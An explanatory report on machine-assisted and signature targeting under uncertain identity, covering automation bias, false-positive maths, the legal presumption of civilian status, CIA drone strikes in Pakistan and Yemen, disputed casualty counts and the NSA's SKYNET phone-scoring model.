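# Machine-assisted targeting when the identity of the target is uncertain

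## What a distant operator can know about a person

Machine-assisted targeting is the use of software to help armed forces find, identify and choose people or things to attack. The software draws on drone video, satellite images, intercepted messages and phone locations, and the soldiers who receive its output may be in a different country from the person on the screen. It is usually called a decision-support system, which is a program that gathers data and recommends or ranks targets for a person to approve. Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Saying "AI"*, trace decision-support software in general to the 1970s, when it ran on intricate decision trees. Newer systems learn their patterns from data.

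A personality strike targets a named individual. In a signature strike, the attacker selects people for their behaviour without knowing their names. The evidence usually comes from a pattern of life, a record of where a person, a vehicle or a building's occupants go and what they do over time. *Civilian Casualties and the Struggle for Transparency* (2019), a briefing from The Soufan Center, a New York research group, describes the targets of signature strikes as typically "military age males" whose routines are often associated with militants.

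American forces ordinarily need "positive identification" before they fire, which means reasonable certainty that the target is lawful and does not require knowing a person's name. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for the whole US military, defines the term by technique, as identification through visual recognition, electronic systems, friend-or-foe signals or other "physics-based" methods. These methods suit a tank or an aircraft, which has a known shape and gives off known signals, but are much less useful for identifying a man in ordinary clothes. The instruction leaves each major command to set its own procedures.

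### One target in six steps

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* uses an invented example to describe the whole process in six steps: collecting data, watching, identifying, selecting, striking and assessing. Airwars, a British group that records civilian harm from air strikes, made it with the AI Now Institute and released it in July 2026. The official American cycle also has six phases, which a Joint Chiefs of Staff student guide lists as the commander's objectives, target development, capabilities analysis, the commander's decision, the mission itself and assessment. Starting from the data, as Airwars does, makes it easier to ask what anybody actually knew. Airwars built its example to expose weak points, so it does not show how often things go wrong, though the group states that advanced militaries already use the technology in Ukraine, Gaza, Iran and other places.

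In the story, an army is monitoring a town in enemy territory. Its software scans satellite images for changes and in one month flags twelve unusual sites, including a disused community centre where unmarked trucks come and go. A satellite image shows the outside of a building on one date, but not who is inside or what the building has become since. Inferring that the trucks have a military purpose is shaky, because anomaly detection finds unusual activity, which is not necessarily hostile. The same applies to people. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, supported *BeSTAD* (2025), a paper on detecting anomalies in records of human movement. People break their habits for many reasons, especially during a war, so an unusual movement does not establish that someone is hostile.

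The army next draws a geofence, an electronic boundary, around the centre to track every phone that crosses it. It receives an alert that a SIM card has entered. Shortly afterwards the phone sends a text, which software intercepts and translates as including the words "launching soon". The analyst does not speak the dialect and the duty translator is unavailable. The army has observed the position of a handset and a string of characters. It must infer who is holding the handset, since families share phones and SIM cards change hands. It must also infer what the text means, since "launching" could refer to a boat or a shop as well as a rocket. Wood and colleagues raise the same worry about a commercial system that summarises intercepted speech, because expressions that are harmless in one district can look suspect to anyone who does not know the local usage.

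Identification comes from a telecoms register, which lists the SIM under a 30-year-old man called Christo. He is the subscriber, but nobody has checked that he was carrying the phone that afternoon, even though having a name feels like knowing who was carrying it.

The system then scores Christo from 1 to 10 on how likely he is to belong to the enemy army. He gets a 7, the threshold. The score is based on some social media posts, about a fifth of his Instagram followers, six phone calls in two weeks and three trips near an enemy base. All of that may be accurate, but a barber in a garrison town might have much the same record. The analyst has three minutes, skips part of the evidence and confirms the score. The danger here is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which psychologists have tested in experiments.

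Wood and colleagues think this step differs in kind from the earlier ones. Software that nominates targets can make the same mistakes as software that only processes intelligence, but it also lets people hand over the decision about who might die, and the way a screen presents a recommendation can incline them to agree with it. In *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), Human Rights Watch objects more broadly to replacing the qualitative judgments that the law demands with statistical inference. This is an advocacy group's warning about a tendency and does not measure it, but it fits Christo's case, where a number replaced a judgment about what he had done.

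A false positive is a person or object that a targeting system wrongly marks as a target. Precision is the share of those it marks that really are targets. The base rate is the share of real targets in the population it searches. When that share is tiny, as when an agency screens a country's phone users, even a system with a low error rate can mark mostly the wrong people. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) analyses mathematically how false alerts grow as the population and the data grow. Its main results assume that one person's chance matches are independent of another's. Mass gatherings and disasters break this assumption and push false alerts above the calculated level. War presumably does too, because thousands of people change their movements in the same week when shelling empties a district.

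In the story, command sends a drone. Its video shows trucks at the centre and four people loading what the software labels as large boxes or crates. The software also labels the four as military-aged males, based on their size and gait, and the analyst recommends an urgent strike. Drone video shows little more than shapes and movement. *Person Recognition in Aerial Surveillance* (2025), a survey of a decade of research, describes subjects that appear extremely small and at odd angles, and finds that greater altitude lowers resolution and raises the risk that something blocks the view or that the air distorts it. *Precision Air Warfare*, a law journal article, reports that smoke from burning Kuwaiti oil wells hampered visual identification in the 1991 Gulf War, and notes that fire can make infrared equipment less useful. Nobody in the story has seen inside the crates, and nothing in the chain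 has tied Christo, whose phone started it, to any of the four figures.

### Who is it, is he a target, and who else is there

Official accounts of strikes often fail to separate three questions: who the person is, whether that person is a lawful target, and who else is there. An operator can be right about one and wrong about another. A man firing a mortar is a lawful target even if nobody knows his name. An operator may correctly identify the man holding a tracked phone, but he may still be a civilian. A commander whose name and rank are correct may be asleep in a house with his children.

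The second question is partly about law. Civilians lose their protection from attack only "for such time as they take a direct part in hostilities", a phrase that *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (2026) quotes from the treaties. Members of an armed group can be targets because of their membership, but membership is hard to establish. The Reiss Center on Law and Security, at New York University, points out that a state's own law gives its soldiers their status, while armed groups have no equivalent, and their members may wear no uniform and live among civilians. States therefore look at what a person does for the group. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff (2018) similarly define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary. A camera can record a man driving a truck, but establishing that he was driving it for the enemy takes other evidence.

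Different staff answer the third question, using a different method. Under the 2015 Joint Chiefs of Staff instruction, positive identification is not primarily the job of the analyst who estimates harm to bystanders. That analyst checks the no-strike list, a catalogue of protected places, which helps only if somebody has entered the building in it. At the most detailed level of analysis, the analyst uses tables of population density and a "casualty factor" of either 1.0 or 0.25 for the share of people in a given place likely to become casualties. The expected number of civilian casualties may therefore be based on how many people such a place usually holds, rather than a count of those inside that day. Collateral damage is defined as harm to people and things that are not lawful targets. Because the analyst's estimate is made on the assumption that the target is lawful, it excludes him even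 if he is a civilian.

An Israeli strike in Gaza on 1 April 2024 killed seven people working on an aid delivery by the charity World Central Kitchen. The Australian government's report, DFAT's *Special Adviser Public Report on the Government of Israel's Response* (2024), gives their names and employers. The army knew the charity was present. By the army's account in The Jerusalem Post, it telephoned the charity's headquarters, which tried its staff in the field and got no answer. But when vehicles left a warehouse, the drone unit thought they were different vehicles, or that about four Hamas men had joined or taken over the convoy. Military officials told reporters that soldiers had also mistaken a bag for a rifle, according to Michigan Public (2024).

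World Central Kitchen had painted its logo on the roof of at least one vehicle. The Israeli army said its cameras could not pick out the logos at night. Bellingcat judged from photographs of the wreckage, in *Strike That Killed World Central Kitchen Workers* (2024), that the markings were probably visible from above, depending on the optics. Both statements can be true, because a thermal camera registers heat and may miss paint that an ordinary camera would show in daylight. Mark Binskin, who led the Australian inquiry, concluded that the unit had probably mistaken the convoy's armed guards for Hamas operatives, according to ABC News' *Australian inquiry blames Israeli military failings for fatal drone attack*. Even if a Hamas fighter had been aboard, the crew would still have had to ask who else was in the vehicle.

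### The legal rule on doubt

Under Article 50(1) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, a person whose status is in doubt "shall be considered to be a civilian". Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one, and to call the attack off if it becomes apparent that it is not. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for houses, schools and other places normally in civilian use. More than 170 states have ratified the Protocol, but the United States has not. Britain applies the Article 50(1) presumption only where doubt is "substantial". The presumption covers wars between states. Most American drone strikes since 2001 have been in conflicts with armed groups, and the written law for those conflicts has no matching presumption.

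The Pentagon's Law of War Manual, its legal guide for all US forces, initially held that "no presumption of civilian status exists for persons or objects" (2015 edition). In doubtful cases, commanders could attack based on the information they had, but not on merely speculative grounds. The manual's drafters thought a presumption would demand more certainty than combat allows and would reward fighters who hide among civilians. The United States lodged a reservation in the same terms against NATO's targeting doctrine.

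In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position in an update to its Law of War Manual. Under the revised text, commanders "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. Caroline Krass, then the department's general counsel, described this as a legal duty in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She added that commanders could still make timely decisions based on good-faith assessments.

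Some military lawyers objected to the new wording. Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, law professors at West Point, argued in Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023) that it goes further than the treaty, because Article 50(1) presumes civilian status only when there is doubt, whereas the manual starts from that presumption for everyone. They feared this would cause hesitation in combat. Another contributor to the same West Point site, in *2023 DOD Manual Revision – Practical Concerns*, complained that doubt "almost always exists" in targeting and that lawyers could not tell a commander how much certainty would overcome the presumption. Voss (2023), in *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department's Law of War Manual*, also found confusion over how to apply it.

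The complaint about the missing threshold is the stronger one. A score of seven out of ten "indicates" something, but the revised passage does not settle whether it indicates enough. A fixed number may be the wrong standard, however. Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, resist treating certainty as a single threshold, and some treaty states already weigh the doubt against the risk of holding fire. That is sensible for a patrol under attack, but an analyst who has watched a building for a month and is in no danger has much less excuse for striking while in doubt.

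### Counting and classifying the dead

The sixth step is assessment. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Methodology for Combat Assessment* (2019) divides this step in the US military into assessments of battle damage, collateral damage and the performance of the munitions. Much of the evidence is more overhead video, which has the same limits as before the strike, so a crew can count bodies in a road but not those under a collapsed roof.

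Classifying the dead as fighters or civilians is harder than counting them. A body without a uniform shows little about the person's status. That status can depend on what the person did for an armed group or was doing at the time of the strike, and the evidence may have been lost when the person died. A rifle in the ruins is weak evidence in places where households keep guns for protection. Men of fighting age are the hardest to classify. If the attacker labeled them as fighters before the strike and nobody visits the site, there will be no new evidence that could change the label.

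Official and independent counts of civilian deaths start from different evidence. The military has its strike log, video and secret intelligence. When it receives a report of civilian deaths, it decides whether the report is credible, a step called a civilian harm assessment. Outside investigators start on the ground with names, relatives, hospital lists, photographs and local news. They can find victims who were missed on video, but they may also count a fighter as a civilian because his relatives call him one, or blame the wrong air force. To match a death to a strike, they need to know where and when the strike took place. According to The Soufan Center, the Pentagon stopped publishing that information for Syria in late 2018.

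The Pentagon's own capacity to check has since shrunk. Turse (2026), in *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reported from an unreleased official document that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence went from 40 staff to nine during 2025. Officials told Turse that the remaining nine could not investigate major civilian casualty incidents. The centre also scrapped a database of civilian harm records and began developing an AI assistant to speed up assessments. Rose and Allam (2026), in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway*, reported in August 2026 that senior officers had advised Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to keep the wider civilian-protection programme, and that a partial restoration was possible.

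## Signature strikes in Pakistan and Yemen, 2008–2016

For years the CIA ran a secret drone campaign in Pakistan's tribal districts, along the Afghan border, and in many strikes it did not know the names of the people it killed. Researchers can use leaked records, an official count from 2016 and several unofficial counts to compare what the operators saw with what the government later recorded about the dead.

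### The 2008 change

Until early 2008, American operators had to confirm that they had found a particular militant leader before they attacked. President George W. Bush's security advisers then relaxed the rule, allowing operators to hit a convoy with the characteristics of al-Qaeda or Taliban leaders on the run, as long as they judged the risk to civilians to be low. The New York Times revealed the change that February, in an article reprinted by The Tech (2008).

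Bush lowered the threshold again in the summer. Micah Zenko's *Targeted Killings and Signature Strikes* quotes an official from his administration who called the new test a "reasonable man" standard and said, "If it seemed reasonable, you could hit it." Zenko, then at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, said in ProPublica's *Have U.S. Drones Become a Counterinsurgency Air Force for Our Allies* that the purpose was to reduce threats to American troops in southern Afghanistan. That helps explain why so many of the dead were foot soldiers.

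The new authority let the CIA rely on "pattern of life" analysis from drone cameras and other sources, as Cloud reported in *CIA drones have broader list of targets* (2010). Analysts could track an unknown man's visits, meetings, calls and emails and look for overlaps with people they already considered militants, according to Engel and Windrem's NBC News investigation, *CIA Didn't Always Know Who It Was Killing In Drone Strikes* (2013). A former senior intelligence official told NBC that up to half the strikes at the campaign's height, in 2009 and 2010, were signature strikes.

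Barack Obama inherited the practice. By Zenko's account, the CIA's deputy director told Obama that the drones could see many military-age men associated with terrorist activity, "but we don't necessarily know who they are". Obama replied that this was not good enough for him, but let the strikes continue. Officials told the Los Angeles Times, in *U.S. put new restrictions on CIA drone strikes in Pakistan* (2011), that the rules in Yemen did not allow signature strikes. In April 2012, Obama authorised the CIA and the military's special operations command to carry them out there.

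### What each signature proves

The U.S. government did not publish its signatures. ProPublica's *How Does the U.S. Mark Unidentified Men in Pakistan and Yemen* collected the ones that officials, most of them anonymous, had described to reporters. Some of these signatures prove much more than others.

Assembling a car bomb is hostile no matter who does it, so an operator who actually sees it happening has good evidence even without knowing the person's identity. Possession of explosives is weaker evidence in a district with many chromite mines, because miners use explosives too. Operators can see physical training from the air but can't see what it is for. One official repeated a joke that the CIA took "three guys doing jumping jacks" for a terrorist camp.

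Several of the signatures involve weapons: large groups of armed men, or armed men in pickup trucks heading for the Afghan border. Landay noted in *Obama’s drone war kills ‘others,’ not just al Qaida leaders*, an investigation for the McClatchy newspapers, that militants and ordinary tribesmen in the tribal districts dressed alike, and that carrying a weapon was a centuries-old Pashtun custom. A sign is useful only if it is much more common among fighters than among everyone else. Suppose, for illustration, that 90% of fighters and 60% of other men carry weapons, and that one man in twenty is a fighter. Seeing that a man is armed then raises the chance that he is a fighter from 5% to about 7%. Seeing him drive towards the border raises it further, though other people use the same roads.

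Convoys are also ambiguous. In 2013 American special forces bombed a wedding convoy in Yemen. The Pentagon denied any civilian deaths, while anonymous CIA officials criticised the unit responsible, according to Woods (2016). Chris Woods set up the drone project at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism and later ran Airwars.

Other signatures depend on association, such as travelling to or from a known al-Qaeda compound or "consorting with known militants". Landay found cases in which the CIA blew up vehicles only days after watching them visit the sites of earlier drone attacks, which relatives of the dead would also visit. Cameron Munter, a former American ambassador to Pakistan, gave a looser description, saying that the definition was a male between 20 and 40. Age and sex do not show what a man has done, though Munter's remark sounds more like a complaint than a written rule.

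Officials replied that they combined signs over days of surveillance. Combining signs helps if each adds new information, but a man who lives beside a militant compound may be armed, meet militants and drive past their checkpoints, all because of where he lives.

In Yemen the reported signatures were stricter and usually required a plot against Americans or the presence of an al-Qaeda leader. Experts told ProPublica that some strikes there still appeared to target local militants.

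Behaviour can also mislead operators who are looking for a named man. On 18 February 2010 the CIA expected Badruddin Haqqani, a leader of an Afghan insurgent network, at a relative's funeral. Watching by drone, its operators picked out a man whom the mourners greeted with particular deference, and after the funeral they destroyed his car. The man was Badruddin's younger brother, Mohammad. Landay reports that friends called Mohammad a religious student with no part in terrorism, while the American intelligence report described him as an active member of the network but not a leader. The strike also killed at least one other person in the car, whom the report did not identify.

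### The leaked CIA records

Landay's April 2013 article drew on top-secret reports covering most of the strikes in 2006–2008 and 2010–2011. The CIA estimated that it had killed up to 482 people in the twelve months to September 2011. At least 265 of them were not senior al-Qaeda leaders but people the agency had "assessed" as Afghan, Pakistani or unknown extremists. Of the 95 strikes that year, 43 hit groups other than al-Qaeda. At the time, the administration was saying publicly that it authorised strikes only against specific senior leaders of al-Qaeda and associated forces.

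The 265 include many people whom the CIA had assigned to a group, so the figure does not show what share of the dead it could not assign to one. NBC's records come closer to showing this. They cover 114 strikes in Pakistan and Afghanistan between 3 September 2010 and 30 October 2011, which killed about 600 people. For 26 of the strikes, which caused about a quarter of the deaths, the records describe the dead only as "other militants", a label the CIA used when it could not determine a dead person's affiliation. For four more, they list only "foreign fighters". The NBC and Landay documents overlap in time and apparently in content, so NBC's figures are not an independent check on Landay's.

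Many of the "other militants" were probably fighters, although their affiliation was unknown. Half a dozen current and former officials told NBC that signature strikes generally killed combatants, even when nobody knew which ones. The Associated Press asked Pakistani villagers about ten strikes in 2012, and they said that about 70% of the dead were militants and the rest were civilians or tribal police.

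The CIA's figure for civilian deaths is much harder to believe. Both sets of records list one civilian death. Landay dates it to 22 April 2011, when missiles hit a house in North Waziristan and killed at least 25 people. Seven news organisations reported at least five civilian deaths, including three children. Woods and Serle (2013) recount that investigators sent by the Associated Press and the Bureau confirmed that women and children had died. Two months later, John Brennan, Obama's counter-terrorism adviser, said publicly that the campaign had not caused a single collateral death in almost a year. The Bureau then sent the administration a list of 45 civilians killed in that period. None of them seem to appear in the records McClatchy obtained.

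Zenko saw NBC's documents before the broadcast. He argues in *Refining the Obama Administration's Drone Strike Narrative* that a total of one civilian death is plausible only if the government counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant. That method would still not explain the total, because children were killed on 22 April.

Pakistan's own records have a similar gap. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Leaked Pakistani document contradicts US accounts of drone strikes* (2014) describes a secret file that local officials compiled from informants, covering more than 300 strikes between 2006 and 2013. Partway through the file, the officials abruptly stopped routinely recording civilian deaths.

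### The meeting at Datta Khel, March 2011

On 16 March 2011, tribesmen met in an open field near the bazaar at Datta Khel, in North Waziristan, to settle a dispute over a chromite mine. They sat in two adjacent circles and held a jirga, the traditional meeting for resolving disputes. *Drone Strikes on a Jirga in Datta Khel* (2013), a reconstruction by the London research group Forensic Architecture, reports that the talks lasted two days. On 17 March, American drones fired about four missiles at the meeting.

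Some Taliban were there. They acted as the area's authorities, settling disputes between tribes and taxing the mine operators' exports. An intelligence official said in The Tech (2011) that 13 of the 32 people present were Taliban fighters, that 11 of them died, and that the rest of the dead were elders and tribesmen.

American officials described a large group of heavily armed men who had behaved "in a manner consistent with Al Qaeda-linked militants". A former official confirmed to NBC that it was a signature strike. "Consistent with" is a low standard, since armed men sitting in circles to discuss a mine could also meet it. The cameras could show how many men had gathered, but not what they were saying, which would have revealed why they were meeting. Pakistan's army already knew why. Brigadier Abdullah Dogar, its commander in Waziristan, said it had received a request about the meeting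 ten days earlier, according to a record kept by Airwars.

The CIA's records list 20 to 22 dead, all as "other militants". A local farmer counted 42 coffins at the funeral and supplied the victims' names. Pakistan's government said more than 40 civilians had died, and Pakistani officials and villagers told the Associated Press that 38 non-combatants had died. *Living Under Drones* (2012), a Stanford Law School and NYU School of Law report that drew on interviews with survivors and witnesses, gives a figure of about 40 dead. If there were 42 coffins, the intelligence official's total of 32 people present is too low. Even by his figures, most of the men in the field were not Taliban.

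The strike on the jirga set off a debate inside the administration. That summer the White House gave the State Department more say in each attack and promised to tell Pakistan before striking a particularly large group. Such a warning might have saved the jirga, since the Pakistani army could have explained what the gathering was. A congressional aide quoted in the Los Angeles Times doubted that the new rules had changed much.

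### Two hostages, January 2015

In May 2013 Obama announced that strikes outside war zones would require "near certainty" that no civilians would be harmed. He also indicated that signature strikes would stop after 2014. Several officials later admitted that nobody had enforced the deadline, according to a New York Times report carried by NDTV (2015).

In the weeks before the strike, drone surveillance showed four men coming and going at a compound in Pakistan's Shawal Valley, while analysts listened to mobile phone calls. The CIA concluded that a senior al-Qaeda figure was there with his aides, but it did not know the identity of anyone in the buildings (*Deaths of 2 Western hostages won't end U.S. drone strikes*, Los Angeles Times, 2015). The CIA struck the compound on 14 or 15 January (newspapers differ on the date). It then saw people pull six bodies from the rubble, where it had expected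 four.

The other two were Warren Weinstein, an American, and Giovanni Lo Porto, an Italian, both aid workers whom al-Qaeda had been holding hostage. Intelligence agencies took until April to conclude with high confidence that the strike had killed them, partly because they could not send investigators to the site.

The president's spokesman, Josh Earnest, said that the target was the compound rather than any particular person, according to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Josh Earnest, 4/23/2015* (2015). Officials had been nearly certain that al-Qaeda leaders used the compound, which was correct, and that no civilians would be harmed, which was wrong. One of the dead was Ahmed Farouq, an American al-Qaeda leader. The government had not known he was there either, according to the White House's *Statement by the Press Secretary*.

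The second judgment rested on hundreds of hours of video in which nobody saw a hostage. Pattern-of-life surveillance records people who come and go, so it can miss a prisoner kept in a cellar, as Lo Porto may have been. An Italian autopsy found no blast wounds, which suggested that he had suffocated, according to the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Sorry for killing your son, CIA tells drone strike victim's family* (2016). The surveillance also had gaps, during which his captors could have moved him. Andrea Saccucci, the family's lawyer, found it hard to believe that the two hostages had spent 24 hours a day underground for a month.

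American officials told the Lo Porto family that separate teams of analysts had examined the intelligence before and after the strike and concluded that everyone had followed the rules. If so, the rules allowed a lack of sightings to count as near certainty that nobody else was there. There may also have been an earlier failure. According to Airwars, the CIA had reportedly spotted a Western hostage in Pakistan a year before and had not kept that person under drone surveillance. The United States gave the family €1.2 million.

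Obama had also secretly exempted the CIA in Pakistan from the requirement that a target pose an imminent threat to Americans. Citing the Wall Street Journal, Dawn's *Obama gave CIA secret waiver for Pakistan drone strikes* reports that without the exemption the agency would have had to gather more intelligence, which could have saved the hostages. It might have, but more evidence about the four men's plans would not necessarily have revealed the two captives.

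Serle (2015) found that signature strikes returned to Yemen as well in the first half of 2015. That June, news reports revealed that a strike had killed an al-Qaeda leader without the CIA knowing he was there (News Sniffer, *CIA didn't know strike would hit al-Qaeda leader*).

### The official count and its rivals

On 1 July 2016 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, published its first total of strikes and deaths. Its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016) lists 473 strikes between Obama's inauguration in January 2009 and the end of 2015, which killed 2,372 to 2,581 combatants and 64 to 116 non-combatants. The count leaves out Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria, and does not name the countries it includes. They were probably Pakistan, Yemen, Somalia and Libya, according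 to Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016).

For the same years the Bureau estimated 256 civilian deaths in Pakistan, 124 in Yemen and fewer than ten in Somalia. Its total of 380 to 390 is more than three times the official maximum. Woods says that New America, a Washington think tank, and Long War Journal, a website that tracks militants, reached similar tallies. According to ODNI, outside estimates ranged from just over 200 to slightly more than 900.

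Woods also points to two strikes, one at Datta Khel that killed at least 35 civilians and a 2009 cruise missile attack in Yemen that killed 41, 22 of them children. He argues that these two strikes alone killed more civilians than the government admitted for all its strikes. Their combined toll of 76 exceeds the official minimum but not the maximum. If ODNI included both, it found at most 40 non-combatant deaths in the other 471 strikes.

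Differences in sources explain some of the gap. The Bureau relies on news reports and official statements, with some visits to the area. ODNI argued that secret intelligence could show that a dead man belonged to an armed group when reporters had taken him for a civilian. It added that terrorist groups plant false stories in the local press. Both arguments are reasonable for adult men, but they do little to explain why children are missing from the official count. ODNI published no figures for individual strikes, so nobody outside the government can check which strikes account for the difference. ODNI's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017) added another 53 strikes.

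ODNI's definition of "non-combatant" excludes members of an enemy force, people taking a direct part in hostilities, and anyone "targetable in the exercise of U.S. national self-defense". Who falls in the last group depends on the government's own view of whom it may attack.

The outside trackers differ among themselves, partly because New America keeps a separate category for people whose status it cannot establish. Singh, in *A Meta-Study of Drone Strike Casualties*, compared their figures for drone strikes in Yemen from 2002 to late 2013:

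| Tracker | Militants | Civilians | Unknown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New America | 582–768 | 64–66 | 32–51 | 678–885 |
| Long War Journal | 389 | 84 | no category | 473 |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | not given | 44–106 | no category | 557–860 |

New America's civilian figure looks precise because it lists doubtful cases separately. If all of them were civilians, its maximum would rise from 66 to 117, slightly above the Bureau's. The totals also differ by hundreds, so the trackers disagree about which strikes and deaths to include, as well as how to classify the dead.

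### The dispute over military-age men

In May 2012 the New York Times reported that the administration "in effect counts all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants" unless explicit intelligence proved them innocent after their deaths. Counter-terrorism officials defended this as simple logic, saying that people near a top al-Qaeda operative were probably "up to no good".

In 2016, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) denied that the government deemed "all military-aged males in the vicinity of a target" to be combatants. It stated that men of military age could be non-combatants, and that its range for non-combatant deaths included people whom there was too little basis to call combatants. Counting them this way would match the treaty presumption that a person whose status is in doubt is a civilian.

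The denial rules out a blanket policy, but not a looser one in which an unknown man is presumed a combatant unless evidence clears him. Current and former officials described roughly that procedure to NBC, in which the CIA moved a dead person out of the combatant category only if a preponderance of evidence after the strike showed that he was a civilian. PeaceWomen's *Sex and Drone Strikes* cites the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group, as saying that officials had also not denied presuming that unknown men killed in a strike were militants.

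The leaked NBC records count about 150 "other militants" (a quarter of 600) in 14 months, more than the total for seven years in ODNI's estimate, which was at most 116 non-combatants. The comparison is rough because NBC's records include Afghanistan and ODNI's do not. Still, it suggests that the government classified most people of unknown affiliation as militants rather than as doubtful cases. It apparently did this with tribal elders at Datta Khel.

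### Whether the near-certainty rule saved lives

Obama's rule set four conditions: a continuing and imminent threat to Americans, no feasible way to capture the target, near certainty about who or what the target was, and near certainty that no civilians would die. The earlier standard had been "reasonable" certainty. The full guidelines came out only in August 2016. They assigned decisions to the White House's National Security Council and included a process for approving signature strikes, according to The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016).

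Civilian deaths in Pakistan certainly fell. In the Bureau's data they averaged about 12 a month before July 2011 and fewer than two afterwards. To find out whether the rule was responsible, Raman, Lushenko and Kreps (2021), in *Double Standards*, used a regression discontinuity design. The method fits one trend line to the months before a cutoff date and another to the months after it, then measures the gap between the lines at the cutoff. In simplified form,

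deaths in month *m* = α + β × (1 if the rule is in force, otherwise 0) + trend over time + error,

where β is the effect of the rule, provided that nothing else affecting civilian deaths changed abruptly at the same moment. The study's main estimate is 12 fewer civilian deaths a month, or about two fewer per strike. The researchers also simulated what would have happened without the rule, by giving later strikes the death tolls of randomly chosen earlier ones, and estimated that it had prevented 320 deaths.

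The study's cutoff date is a weakness. Obama announced the near-certainty rule in May 2013, but the study sets the cutoff at July 2011, based on interviews with former officials and a statistical search for a break in the death figures. Testing for a fall in deaths at a date chosen partly because deaths fell then makes a significant result more likely. July 2011 also comes just after the White House began tightening the programme in response to the Datta Khel strike, so the method cannot separate the effect of the rule from the effect of those changes. The strike, which killed around 40 people, also falls four months before the cutoff, and the design gives a lot of weight to each month that close to it.

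The estimate is also statistically fragile. By the most cautious of the study's three calculations, a drop that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time if the rule had no effect, above the usual 5% threshold. When the researchers widened the window to 48 months on each side, the estimate fell to about 8.5 deaths and the probability rose to 14%. They found no break in deaths per strike at the cutoff, although the average was lower afterwards. The number of strikes is also unclear, since the text gives 351 but the figures in the summary table add up to 430.

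Raman and colleagues acknowledge that militants may have changed their behaviour, and that the most dangerous targets may already have been dead, but they found no sudden change in the number of strikes or of combatant deaths. They attribute the fall in civilian deaths partly to a shift from behavioural signatures to positive identification. However, the CIA was still carrying out signature strikes in Pakistan in 2015, so stricter rules to protect bystanders are a more plausible explanation than better knowledge of the targets. The evidence supports a real fall in civilian deaths from about 2011, though not the precise figure of 12 a month, and tighter rules are a likely cause.

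Donald Trump loosened the rules in 2017 and Joe Biden tightened them again in October 2022, according to a New York Times report archived by News Sniffer. Strikes on people whose names the operators did not know resumed in 2025, against targets at sea.

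## Phone data as identification: SKYNET and Operation Haymaker

The CIA's signatures in Pakistan depended on analysts who watched one group of people at a time. In the same years, the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the US government, was testing software called SKYNET that could search a whole country's phone records for suspicious behaviour. Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked two slide presentations about it, and The Intercept, a news site, published them in May 2015. In Afghanistan, a military campaign named Operation Haymaker used phone signals at a later stage of targeting, to find the person a drone would attack.

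### How SKYNET ranked phones

The NSA wanted to find couriers who carried messages for al-Qaeda's senior leaders. The main presentation, NSA's *SKYNET* (2015), dated 5 June 2012, describes how analysts started with a handful of phones they believed couriers used and searched for others that "behave similarly". The search covered about 55 million "selectors", here phone and SIM numbers, that had appeared in Pakistan and had not left Pakistan or Afghanistan. The data was metadata, which records when and where a phone connects to the network and which numbers it calls, but not what anyone says. The NSA's other *SKYNET* (2015) presentation, on "behavior analytics", names Pakistan's major telecoms companies as the source of the call records.

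The software turned each phone's records into 80 features. The second presentation lists behaviour that analysts considered revealing, such as overnight trips, visits to airports, frequent power-downs, swapping SIM cards or handsets, and receiving calls without making any. A lorry driver might do several of these things in an ordinary week. In one sample search, analysts looked for people who had travelled from Peshawar to Faisalabad or Lahore and back in the past month.

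The analysts first tried averaging the known couriers' features and scoring every other phone by its distance from that average. To find half the couriers, they had to accept a false-positive rate (the share of ordinary phones wrongly flagged as couriers') of at least 20%, or 11 million phones if applied to 55 million. The method did much worse when they compared the couriers only with phones that had stayed in the region.

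They got far better results from a random forest, a standard machine-learning method that builds many decision trees, each from a random part of the data. Each tree sorts phones with yes-or-no tests, such as whether a phone connects to more than a certain number of cell towers, and the trees' combined results give each phone a score. With features based on outgoing activity, the random forest found half the couriers at a false-positive rate of 0.18%. The analysts then added training examples by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier" and keeping mobile numbers with "interesting" travel patterns, and the false-positive rate fell to 0.008%.

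### A test on seven phones

The NSA had only seven known pairs of phone numbers and SIMs to test on. Its analysts held out one pair at a time, trained the software on the other six and on 100,000 randomly chosen phones, and checked whether it could find the held-out pair. They assumed that none of the random phones belonged to a target.

Patrick Ball, a data scientist who directs the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, told Ars Technica that the NSA's assessment of its model's fit was "completely bullshit" if it had trained and tested the model on the same records, according to Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016). The slides show that the analysts held out each courier, so this criticism does not apply to the couriers. But the slides do not mention holding out any of the 100,000 random phones. If the same phones were used for both training and testing,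 the false-positive rate would look lower than it was, because a random forest can memorise its training examples.

Ball also complained that there were very few known terrorists to learn from, which is harder to answer. Finding three or four of seven couriers is compatible with a true detection rate anywhere from roughly 10% to 90%. The seven pairs may also have belonged to fewer than seven people. If one courier had two phones, training on one would make the other easy to find.

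The improvement to 0.008% also calls for some caution. The analysts had picked the extra examples partly for their travel, so the software was learning what analysts already considered suspicious. Another measure in the same table, based on how high the couriers ranked, got slightly worse.

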